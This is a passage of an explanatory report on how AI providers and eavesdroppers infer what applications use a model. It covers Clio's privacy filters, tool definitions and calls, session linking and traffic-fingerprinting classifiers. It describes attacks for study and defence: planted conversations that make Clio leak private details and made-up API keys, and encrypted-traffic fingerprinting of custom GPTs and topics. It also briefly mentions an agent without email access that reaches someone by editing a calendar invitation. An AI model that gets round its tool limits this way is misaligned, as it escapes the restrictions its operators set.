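The first layer also leaked without any attack. When Claude Haiku 3 summarised the patients' chats, 49% of the summaries still included the disease and 53% included the gender. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what Clio is supposed to remove. Its prompts mention names, phone numbers and addresses, and a disease alone identifies nobody. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a disease becomes identifying when it appears with the person's age, gender and symptoms, and that Clio's own definition of privacy covers such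 details. The same approach can expose business secrets, which matters more to API customers. In a smaller test, it recovered made-up API keys from 56 of 100 coding chats.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned whether the attack was practical. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic wrote that an attack using planted conversations was possible but far too difficult for the reward. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the sampling dates or the researchers' questions. Enough of those conversations would then have to be selected by random sampling, form a tight cluster and pass both automated and human review.

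Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from clusters it planned to publish. They identified no users, but they did inadvertently infer an application. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy breach, since many unrelated people used the project, but it now plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

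Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack. As more outside researchers gain access, more people will know a study's design in advance, and some may have a motive to plant conversations. The attack experiments give good reason to doubt that several imperfect filters together provide a guarantee. They are weaker evidence that a real user faces much danger, because the target's conversation would first have to be among the few that a study samples.

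Differential privacy is a stronger alternative. It adds random noise to limit how much any one conversation can affect the results. Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania, a system that uses this method. With Claude models, the attacker's answers went from always correct to correct about half the time, even at a weak privacy setting. But Urania covers fewer topics, and unusual applications would probably be among the first to disappear from its results.

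### What outside researchers can check

Until recently, outsiders had to accept AI companies' accounts of how people use their models. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain the companies release only the data they want others to see. Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford, points out that no independent source can corroborate that data.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pilot that partly answers this complaint. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They chose the questions but received only clusters and counts. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block findings for being inconvenient.

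The Stanford team classified Claude.ai conversations by their stakes, which ordinary topic labels leave out. It found that more than half involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This suggests that classifiers can look for more than subject matter. But the result depends on Claude's judgement of each conversation, and nobody could read the originals to check it.

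In the pilot, small changes in a question's wording could put conversations into misleading categories. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

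Anthropic also warned the teams that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the text contains little relevant information. For example, if a researcher asked of each CV request, "What does the employer do with the score?", Claude might answer "uses it to shortlist candidates" thousands of times. The resulting cluster would look like strong evidence, even though the requests contained nothing about shortlisting. A much better question would be "Does this text assess a job applicant: yes, no or unclear?", because Claude can usually answer it from the text.

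Cluster sizes need similar caution. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. By that standard, the 1.9% for business and recruitment data is a rough indication that such work exists on the API. Counting answers to the yes-or-no question would better measure how often Claude assesses applicants.

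The pilot teams could not have made that count for the API because Anthropic excluded all data from API, Team and Enterprise customers. If Anthropic includes API traffic in a future study, the larger minimum cluster sizes it has promised would make products built by only a few firms even harder to find.

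## What tool definitions and tool calls reveal

If a request about insulin doses offers the model a function called `get_patient_record`, with a patient number and a ward as inputs, the application is probably connected to a hospital's records, or made to look as if it is. The question alone could have come from a nurse, a novelist or a worried parent. Similarly, software that offers the model `issue_refund` can probably move money, which can't be inferred from a conversation about refunds.

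Tool definitions are useful evidence because they describe what the software can access, which a conversation often leaves out. In a submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the tools an agent can call limit what it can do.

### Adding a rejection tool to the CV product

The sample request from the CV-screening firm offered the model one tool, `save_score`. Here is that tool in more detail, with a second one that the firm might add:

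```
name:         save_score
description:  Store the score for one application.
inputs:       application_id   whole number
              score            whole number, 0 to 100
              reasons          list of two sentences

name:         send_rejection
description:  Email the applicant to say they were not selected.
              Use when the score is below 50. Cannot be undone.
inputs:       application_id   whole number
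              template         "not_shortlisted" or "role_filled"
```

With `save_score` alone, the request could come from the screening firm, the university's bias test or the coaching service, any of which might store a number. The second tool makes the coaching service very unlikely, because a coach has no reason to reject a paying customer. It also suggests that the firm can contact applicants, that the model's output can end an application, and that the cut-off is 50. The bias test remains possible, because researchers who wanted a realistic test might copy the firm's tools along with its system prompt.

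A tool definition shows only that the model could call the rejection tool, while a tool call shows that it did, and for which application. If the model calls the scoring and rejection tools in the same response, no recruiter can have seen the score before the model made the rejection call. The firm's software could still hold the email until somebody approves it.

A pause before the next request can hint at such approval. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), several of them at Ant Group, studied two weeks of traffic on a large agent platform. After the model used a tool that asks the user a question, the next request typically arrived 47 seconds later, compared with a typical gap of about one second between requests. If the CV firm added a tool called `request_approval` and the results always came back within a second, a provider would have good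 reason to doubt that anyone was reading the applications.

The absence of a rejection tool is much weaker evidence than its presence, because the firm's own code can send rejections without involving the model. Suppose a provider has 100 customers that score CVs, and 30 of them reject applicants automatically:

| | Rejects automatically | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a rejection tool | 10 | 2 | 12 |
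| Gives it no such tool | 20 | 68 | 88 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of a provider's 100 customers reject automatically. If the provider flagged the 12 customers that have a rejection tool, it would be right about 10 of them, a precision of 83%, but it would find only 10 of the 30 that reject automatically, a recall of 33%. The absence of a rejection tool would lower the chance that a customer rejects automatically only from 30% to 23%.

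### How accurate the definitions are

Developers have a reason to describe their tools properly, since the model uses the descriptions to choose which tool to call. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software, because many of these tools have public code.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 MCP tools with their code. They asked a language model whether each pair matched, then asked it to look for a mismatch, and used a third prompt to settle disagreements. About 10% of the descriptions didn't match the code.

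The most common fault was overclaiming, where a tool does less than its description promises, which would lead a provider to overestimate what an application can do. Hidden effects, which the description leaves out, are more worrying for someone trying to work out an application's consequences. Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that also saves each city the user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Similarly, the CV firm's `save_score` function could store the score and then email a rejection if it is below 50. The developer may not have meant to hide anything, since code often changes after the description is written.

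Many definitions also contain little detail. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 65% of 1,856 tools had only a basic description of their function. Only 325 used the annotations field, where a developer can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Input descriptions tended to include more detail about how the tool operates, so a provider may learn more from an input such as `template: "not_shortlisted"` than from the tool's description. However, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found wrong input meanings in 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to models), and repeated tool names in 73% of them.

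These studies are only a rough guide to API traffic, because developers of public tools write for strangers, while the CV firm writes its tools for its own product. The firm's tool descriptions might be better than public ones, because it tests the tools every day, or much worse, because nobody outside the firm will read them.

General-purpose tools reveal much less than specific ones. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, 81% of tool calls ran a command or searched and read files, although the work ranged from coding to data analysis and office tasks. If the CV firm replaced its two tools with one called `run_command`, the definition would fit almost any agent. The provider would have to read the commands instead, which might include one that runs a script called `email_rejected.py`.

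Even an accurate list of narrow tools can understate what an agent can do. Anthropic describes an agent with no access to email that gets a message to someone by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A provider checking that agent's tools for ways to contact people could easily overlook the calendar.

### Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic couldn't see how its API customers had built their agents, so it based much of its February 2026 study of agent autonomy on individual tool calls, using a random sample of 998,481 from its public API.

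Claude classified each call after reading it in context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. It could answer "not inferable" or "other", which should reduce forced guesses, a problem Anthropic later warned Clio's outside users about. Anthropic published the full classification prompts in an appendix. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sampled traffic, so they checked Claude's answers against internal data where they could.

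Claude also gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. For risk, 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. For autonomy, a low score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. Here are some of the clusters at the extremes:

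| Cluster, in brief | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden code to steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running automated system health checks | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and recommends using the scores only to compare actions. Even then, some comparisons look odd. For example, trading cryptocurrency had a lower average risk score than giving out fire safety information (3.6). Claude may have judged many of the trades to be small or simulated, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

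Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. If a cluster called "record the results of job applications" contained 90 calls to `save_score` with a risk of 2 and 10 calls to `send_rejection` with a risk of 6, its average risk would be 2.4, only slightly above the 2 it would have without any rejections.

Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

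Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who supervise less closely. It couldn't test the second explanation on the API because it had no direct measure of how long each person had been using an agent.

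### Which way the labels err

The sample contains nearly a million calls, so chance probably had little effect on these results. Anthropic puts the margin of error at less than half a percentage point for the share of each field, such as software engineering. Errors in Claude's labels are a much bigger problem, though Anthropic knows which direction they tend to go in the labels for human involvement.

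Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved. It sometimes reported a human when there was none, because a transcript can contain a person's words, such as a message the agent is moderating, even if nobody is supervising the agent. The CV product could easily cause the same mistake, since every request contains an applicant's account of their career and a system prompt that mentions recruiters.

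Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. It also expects that no more than 80% of calls, the figure for safeguards, have direct human oversight.

Those bounds apply only to human involvement that Claude could have seen in the transcript, not to later review of the work. If the CV firm's recruiters read every application the next morning, Claude could correctly find no human in the transcript and still misrepresent the product. So the 73% could be too high as a measure of people supervising agents while they work, and too low as a measure of people checking the results at some point.

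The 0.8% figure could be too high or too low. Some of the apparently irreversible actions may have been trades that nobody executed, or steps in a test. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were evaluations, in which developers check how a model responds to a harmful task. But the labels can also miss real consequences. For example, a call to `save_score` looks easy to undo because the firm can overwrite the number, but the firm's software may use that number at midnight to send a rejection.

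Anthropic similarly wrote in its submission to the US government that whether an action is consequential often depends on "deployment context the model cannot see". A better classifier would not solve this problem, because that context isn't in the text.

### Calls are not products

Sampling by call gives extra weight to applications that make many calls, much as Claude Code's many small requests skewed Anthropic's task figures for February. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample reflects the volume of agent activity, which may differ from the mix of products.

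Data from Zheng and colleagues suggest how large the distortion could be. They had session records for 11.7 million requests in about 948,000 sessions. The median session had two requests, but the busiest 5% of sessions produced 56% of all requests, so a request picked at random would probably come from one of those busy sessions.

A provider could pick accounts at random, then pick one call from each. That would stop coding agents from dominating the sample, but it would give a hobbyist's script the same weight as a screening firm used by hundreds of employers. A reseller's account would also count once, however many products it served. The provider could also give each session equal weight if it could link calls into sessions, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link independent API requests.

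### Linking requests into sessions

A session can reveal things that no single call does. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's CV, searches the web for the applicant's name, saves a lower score and sends a rejection. Looking at each call separately, the provider could label them "read document", "search the web", "update record" and "send email". Only the whole sequence shows that the product may be rejecting people because of what it finds about them online.

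When integrators resend the whole conversation with each request, a provider can group requests into sessions by looking for an earlier request whose text forms the start of a later one. *SMetric* (Wang et al.) used this idea to reconstruct sessions in traffic from a commercial coding-agent service. The records contained no readable text. They stored each prompt as a series of hashes, one per 512-token block, and identical blocks produced identical hashes.

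They linked two requests if both came from the same user ID, the second was exactly one turn further into its conversation, and its hashes began with the full series from the first. In the CV product, with letters standing for the hashes of complete blocks, three requests might look like this:

```
Application 20417, first request     A B C D E
Recruiter's question about 20417     A B C D E F
Application 20418, first request     A B P Q R
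```

The first two belong together. The third shares blocks A and B because they contain the firm's instructions and most of the job description, but it has a different CV after them. Comparing blocks is much safer than the token-count rule that Nixon and colleagues used on Chutes, which could have joined the two applicants by accident.

But the method relies on agents adding to their history without changing it, and many do something else.

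**Parallel subagents.** A main agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, which work separately and report back. If the CV firm's agent sent one subagent to read the CV and another to check references, each might start with new instructions and none of the main agent's history. The provider would then see three seemingly unrelated conversations. Some frameworks instead give every subagent a copy of the history, so several requests continue from the same point and the session branches. The provider could link these requests by their shared opening but might not be able to tell which branch was the main agent's.

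**Summarised histories.** When a conversation gets too long, an agent may replace the earlier messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. The next request then no longer starts with the old text, so the provider can't link it to earlier requests by matching that text. A provider that stores the text of past traffic could try to restore the link by looking for the summary, which its own model probably wrote, at the start of a later request. This would fail if the integrator edited or translated the summary.

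**Shared keys and user IDs.** Wang and colleagues note that one user ID in their data could stand for a single person or a whole organisation. Long, distinctive histories under a shared ID would still be easy to tell apart, but short ones might not be. If twenty recruiters at one company all opened with the same template and received the same reply, a follow-up could belong to any of them. Some enterprise customers also send their traffic through proxies, which hide the network addresses that might otherwise distinguish the recruiters.

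Small design choices can also prevent requests from matching. An application that put the current time at the top of its system prompt, for example, would change the first block with every request.

Even when the history is intact, a provider can't always tell that a session has begun. *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* (2026), a paper on managing cached prompts, points out that a request with no history could be a one-off or the first turn of a long conversation, so the system it proposes has to predict which. Someone studying old traffic could check whether a follow-up arrived, but if they found none, one might still have come in a form the matching rule missed.

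These difficulties help explain why Wang and colleagues could reconstruct sessions while Anthropic says it has no reliable method. They studied a single coding-agent service and matched requests afterwards, from stored records. They considered live matching impractical because keeping a record of every active session would complicate the software that assigns requests to servers. Anthropic's API serves thousands of customers whose agents may handle history in very different ways. A rule that worked well for coding agents could fail badly on other kinds, and without true session records nobody could tell how often it failed.

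Linking conversations would not necessarily identify an application, because a product like the CV screener starts a new conversation for each applicant. Grouping an account's requests by identical tool definitions might work better. If several requests all offered `save_score` and `send_rejection` with the same inputs, they would very likely come from the same product, whoever was using it. This would work less well for popular agent frameworks, where many unrelated customers share the same standard tools.

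### Products the provider owns

The problem largely disappears when the provider owns the application. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic can link its requests, follow a piece of work from start to finish, and know when users approve actions or interrupt Claude.

Anthropic could therefore measure how long Claude worked before it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed.

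The interruptions suggest that experienced users were still paying attention, although Anthropic points out that these users may take on harder tasks that need more input. A provider looking at individual API calls might have noticed only that experienced users approved fewer actions, and concluded that they had stopped paying attention.

However, Claude Code is not representative of the rest of the API. People use it overwhelmingly for software engineering, where they can run the code to see whether it works. Recruiters have no similar way to check whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. The closest equivalent to Claude Code's interruption rate would be how often recruiters opened a low-scoring CV and changed the result, and the CV firm could record that in its own software without sending it to the model provider.

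## How accurate the inferences are when the truth is known

A provider that labels an account "CV screening" usually cannot look up whether the label is right. The large request traces have no labels to compare with, and the hand checks Anthropic reported for its tool-call study concerned whether a person was involved, not which product made the call.

In a few experiments the truth is known, mostly because the researchers generated the traffic themselves. These experiments test several kinds of guess, from the topic of a chat to whether there is an AI agent on a laptop. Some of the scores are high, but they are not evidence that a provider can recognise its customers' products.

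### Recognising topics in synthetic chats

Clio's 94% accuracy comes from a test on 19,476 synthetic chats. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subjects within each topic and write chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised the chats and grouped them into small clusters without the list of topics. The researchers then gave it the list and had it match each cluster to one of the 20 topics. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time.

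Supplying the 20 topics made the test easier, because Clio only had to choose from a list that contained the right answer. When Clio also had to create the broad categories, the researchers compared the results with the original topics but gave no accuracy score. Most of the categories were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics in one that also covered fixing technology. The chats were probably also tidier than real ones, since Claude wrote them to fit the topics.

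Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of chats, which covered 18 harmful or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to engage with these subjects and partly to overlapping categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Overlap would be a much bigger problem for someone trying to identify applications, because different products can give the model the same task.

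The researchers also read 200 real conversations from Claude.ai, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. None of these conversations came from API customers, whose requests often have long system prompts and no human turn.

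Even a perfect score on this kind of test would show only that Clio had recognised the topics, not the products, their operators or their end users.

### Identifying an application from encrypted traffic

Some security researchers have tried to identify the application itself from much less information. They take the role of an eavesdropper, such as an internet service provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. Encryption stops the eavesdropper from reading messages, but not from recording the time, direction and size of each packet of data.

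Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built AgentPrint to recognise custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs. They picked 50 of the most popular, wrote 150 prompts for each and recorded the traffic while an automated browser used the GPTs. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction per slice. A neural network trained on other recordings of the same 50 GPTs then picks the most likely GPT. Traffic varies with what a GPT does. One that draws diagrams, for instance, sends some text, pauses while an outside service does the drawing, and then triggers several more requests from the user's browser.

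AgentPrint had an average F1 of 0.866 across the 50 GPTs, with each GPT weighted equally. Random guessing would be right about once in 50 attempts.

The researchers made the task harder in some ways, such as by sending identical prompts to GPTs with similar functions. But they also made it easier by leaving out GPTs that used no tools, writing prompts to trigger each GPT's special features, and discarding short replies that contained only text. The CV product returns about 90 tokens of text per applicant, so its traffic is more like what they discarded than what they kept. Among the GPTs they kept, AgentPrint was more likely to confuse those that mostly produced plain text.

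In a second test, some recordings came from GPTs outside the list, and AgentPrint had to identify them as unlisted. Its F1 fell only slightly, to 0.848. However, only about one recording in 18 came from an unlisted GPT (428, compared with 7,311 from listed ones). The 50 listed GPTs accounted for about two-thirds of visits to the 500 most popular, so even an eavesdropper who watched only those 500 would find an unlisted GPT in about one visit in three.

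Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they used. For simulated users in occupations where AI can help with much of the work, the right occupational group was the first guess 41% of the time and among the top three guesses 74% of the time. For 49 real people, it was among the top three 69% of the time, but those guesses were based on the GPTs people said they preferred, not on intercepted traffic. The method requires data on one person's use of several applications, whereas a model provider sees the haulage company's recruiter through one product at most.

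Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether an eavesdropper could infer the type of task. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarisation and code generation, and sent each prompt to ten models 100 times. Using only the timing and size of the responses, their classifiers chose the right category for 67% of unseen prompts, compared with 17% for random guessing. They most often confused code with mathematics. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, but its detailed results give 67.4%.)

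The same researchers recorded teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of job, including contract analysis and bug fixing. The classifier was right about 86% of the time in the detailed results, while the abstract gives a best figure of 90.7%. The researchers ran the models on their own server, so the traffic lacked some of the variation of a busy commercial service, although the paper's title refers to cloud services.

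Their most useful result for application inference is that a classifier became much less accurate when the agents were arranged differently. In some teams a central planner directed the agents, and in others the agents talked to each other directly. A classifier was right 83% of the time when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but only 52% of the time when trained on one and tested on the other, even though the jobs were the same. If the CV firm replaced its single request per applicant with a team of agents, a classifier trained on the old version might no longer recognise the product, even though the product still scored the same kinds of applicants.

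### Telling an agent from its twin

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a detector that works from inside an employer's computers to find AI agents that staff run without the IT department's approval. The detector combines several clues, including which remote service a program contacts, whether the program runs commands, and how someone has configured it.

The detector was tested on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, and the test was repeated five times. It found each agent in most of the runs and never flagged a harmless workload, which gives a precision and recall of 1.00. With so few cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for each figure starts at 0.74, so the detector could still miss a quarter of agents.

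Canale and Soulis give other reasons for caution. They had corrected the detector after it failed on some of these cases, so those cases are no longer a fair test. They also scanned within seconds of starting each agent, while the evidence was fresh. When they instead scanned one intermittent agent at random times, they found it in only 15 of 40 scans.

Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins". Each ran the same script as one of the agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as an index of software packages, instead of an AI model. Two simpler detectors that looked only at behaviour flagged all three twins. The full detector could distinguish the twins from the agents because it checked which service they contacted.

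The CV product's traffic also closely resembles that of the university's bias test and the coaching service. Learning about the customer would help a provider tell them apart more than a better text classifier would.

### The missing test

No one appears to have published a test that compares guesses about an application, based on a system prompt or a set of tool definitions, with what the customer built. Providers may have run such tests privately. The closest published work either uses different evidence or answers an easier question.

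*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the most similar method. It used a language model to label the main AI task in 6,003 workflows from n8n, a platform for building automations. The model's label was right for 192 (96%) of the 200 workflows that the researchers also labelled by hand. But the labels were broad, such as "text generation" and "classification", and "classification" could reasonably describe both the CV product and a spam filter.

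*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) used models to classify an application's role from its source code, for example as an assistant for end users or a tool for developers. On ten code repositories, two models agreed on 95% of the main labels. Agreement is weaker evidence than measured accuracy, because both models can make the same mistake. The models also had access to the source code, which an API provider never receives.

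*PROMPTEVALS* (2025), a dataset of prompt templates sorted into domains, starts from system prompts. One domain, "Human Resources and Recruitment", is more specific than "classification" but could still include the screening product, the coaching service and a payroll assistant.

Other tests identify a component but not its purpose. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) identified the software around the model in 92% of runs with AI agents that attack computer systems. They had only four candidates to choose from, and each could serve almost any purpose.

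### From a fixed list to a changing population

Each of the four main tests asked for a different kind of answer, and none of those answers would settle what the CV firm sells:

| Test | Possible answers | Main score | What a correct answer might say about the CV product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio on synthetic chats (Tamkin and colleagues) | 20 topics | 94% accuracy | It concerns job applications |
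| AgentPrint (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 named GPTs | F1 of 0.866 | Its name, if it were on the list |
| Traffic benchmark (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 6 prompt categories | 67% accuracy | It does something like logical reasoning |
| Agent detector (Canale and Soulis) | Agent or no agent | Precision and recall of 1.00 | It is an AI agent, or it isn't |

A model provider should answer many of these questions more accurately than an eavesdropper, because it can read the text. If a system prompt begins "You help recruiters assess job applications", the provider can tell what the application is for without studying packet sizes. It also knows which model it is running, which Pouryousef and colleagues had to infer from the traffic.

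But an eavesdropper can see some things that a provider can't. AgentPrint's F1 score was 0.866 when its data included traffic between the user's browser and other websites, and 0.824 without that traffic. Similarly, someone watching the haulage company's network might learn which screening product it uses without seeing any of the model requests, which come from the software firm's server.

Most of the tests also give the classifier a fixed list of answers that includes the right one. A longer list makes the task harder. When Pouryousef and colleagues increased the number of candidate models from five to 20, their accuracy at naming the model fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. With a simpler set of traffic measurements, accuracy fell from 76% to 49%. A provider may have thousands of customers, some with several products, and it has no training examples for a product that has just launched.

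System prompts raise the same difficulty. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for identifying which of a known set of system prompts a chatbot is using, through conversation alone. The paper describes real system prompts as "unbounded and ever-changing", so no list will cover them all. It therefore also tests whether two chatbots share a prompt that the investigator has never seen. A provider could likewise start by grouping accounts that seem to run the same kind of product, before trying to name it.

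The traffic tests are also limited because they score single interactions, while a provider needs to classify accounts. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 1% of unrelated requests as CV screening, and the provider flags any account with at least one such label. If the errors were independent, an ordinary account that sent 300 requests would have a 95% chance of being falsely flagged. The provider could instead require a minimum share of matching requests, but it would have to test that rule on whole accounts.

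### Why rare uses produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 10 run CV screening. Its classifier, which now judges whole accounts, catches 95% of the screening firms and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These are better figures than most of the experiments achieved. Even so, most of the flagged accounts would have nothing to do with CV screening:

| | If 10 accounts screen CVs | If 200 accounts screen CVs |
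|---|---|---|
| Screening accounts flagged (95%) | 9.5 | 190 |
| Other accounts flagged (1%) | 99.9 | 98 |
| Total flagged | about 109 | 288 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 66% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. Precision changes because it depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that really do screen CVs. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of other accounts wrongly flagged, then:

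precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

If 10 of 10,000 accounts are used for screening, p is 0.001. At most 10 flags can be correct, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other accounts adds about 100. For a use with only two accounts, such as a tool that ranks patients for a scarce treatment, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. A provider's flags are therefore least reliable for rare uses, some of which have very high stakes.

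The flags would still be useful for deciding whom to ask. Staff could contact 109 customers much more easily than 10,000, and they would probably reach nine or ten of the screening firms. But if the provider automatically suspended every flagged account until its owner gave an explanation, it would interrupt about 100 unrelated businesses.

If only 10 of the provider's 10,000 accounts screened CVs, it could raise only about one false alarm among the other 9,990 for 90% of its flags to be right. It would also struggle to show that its classifier was this accurate. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no mistakes on n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. To be confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000, the provider would need to test the classifier on about 30,000 accounts that it knew did not screen CVs, three times as many accounts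 as it has, and get no false alarms.

An eavesdropper can flag only the clearest cases and accept that others will be missed. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explored this approach for an eavesdropper looking for people who ask an AI model whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on encrypted traffic from 28 models, then projected the results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 of the models, every flag would be correct if the eavesdropper accepted finding only 5% to 20% of the target conversations.

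To find half of the target conversations, the eavesdropper would have to lower the threshold. For nine of those 17 models, the projected precision then falls from 100% to 10.5% or less. Four models are at exactly 10.5%, which is the precision that a single false alarm among about 2,300 background questions would produce. One misclassified question in the test can therefore lower the projected precision so far that about nine in ten flagged conversations would be false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or warn that they extrapolated these figures from a much smaller test.

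A high threshold would suit an eavesdropper who wants to identify a few victims with certainty. It would be much less useful to a provider counting how many of its customers screen job applicants, because it would miss most of them.

A second classifier would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But two classifiers that read the same requests will often make the same mistake. For example, both would probably misclassify a realistic bias test.

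### What a prior declaration would add

Information from outside the traffic can change the base rate. Suppose the provider asks customers to name their sector when they sign up, and 500 of the 10,000 choose recruitment or human resources. Eight of the 10 screening firms are among them. The same classifier would flag about 13 of these 500, and about 61% of those flags would be right, compared with 9% before.

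This is probably too optimistic, because other products in the sector, such as a tool that helps managers write job adverts, resemble CV screening more than a recipe app does. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, only about 24% of its flags would be right. That would still be far better than 9%, and the provider would have about 32 accounts to check.

The two firms that named some other sector would be harder to find. They would now be among 9,500 accounts. The classifier would flag about 97 of these, and only about 2% of those flags would be right. The declaration makes it much easier to find firms that answer accurately but barely helps find those that don't.

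If the provider asked customers a more specific question, such as "Does your product score or rank job applicants?", it would not need to infer the use for those who answered truthfully. It could then use the classifier to look for accounts whose traffic contradicts their answer, and ask those customers again, since they might have launched a new product since signing up.

### How a provider could measure its own accuracy

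A provider could run the missing test itself, since it already has the telemetry and can ask its customers what they have built. It would randomly sample accounts, not requests, and invite their owners to take part. If its guesses were right about 80% of the time, 250 participants would be enough to measure their accuracy to within about five percentage points.

Before seeing the provider's guess, each participant would describe its product in its own words and answer the five questions that the provider hopes to answer from telemetry, which cover the task, the application, the operator, the end users and the use of the output. The researchers should also watch some of the products in use, because a firm may not know how closely its customers review the output.

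A separate team, with no access to these descriptions, would make the guesses. It might see the evidence in stages:

1. request metadata alone;
2. the system prompt and tool definitions;
3. the full text of a sample of requests;
4. the account's name and sign-up details.

At each stage, the team would record a guess and its confidence in that guess before moving on, or answer "can't tell". This would show how much each kind of evidence adds and whether the confidence is justified, for example whether guesses made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

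The study should score each question separately. If the team identified the task correctly for 95% of participants but knew what happened to the output for only 20%, an average would hide the failure that matters most to job applicants.

A random sample would provide little evidence about rare uses. If one account in 1,000 screens CVs, a sample of 250 has only about a 22% chance of including even one. The provider could also invite every account that its classifier flags as CV screening, to measure precision. To estimate recall, it could recruit firms it knows sell CV-screening products and check how many the classifier flags. This estimate would probably be too high, because openly advertised products may be easier to recognise than an employer's internal tool.

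The study should also deliberately include twins, such as bias tests and career coaches, because they are the cases most likely to fool a classifier. The provider should repeat the study with new customers after six months, without adjusting the classifier in between. Otherwise it could have the problem Canale and Soulis describe, where a system does well on the cases its developers used to fix it.

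Canale and Soulis propose a field study. After the employer had informed and consulted its staff, they would run the detector silently on a pilot group's computers for a few weeks and report only totals. They hope to learn how common unapproved agents are and how many false alarms the detector raises among real users.

Accuracy measured only on customers who consent may be too high, because firms with unusual or sensitive products may be both the most likely to refuse and the hardest to identify. A better classifier can't fix this problem. Suppose the provider invites 500 customers, 250 agree, and its guesses are right for 80% of them. If it would have been wrong about every customer that refused, its accuracy across all 500 would be only 40%. The true figure would probably be much closer to 80%, but the provider should publish the refusal rate so that readers can judge.

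## How intermediaries and data limits narrow the view, and what investigations recover

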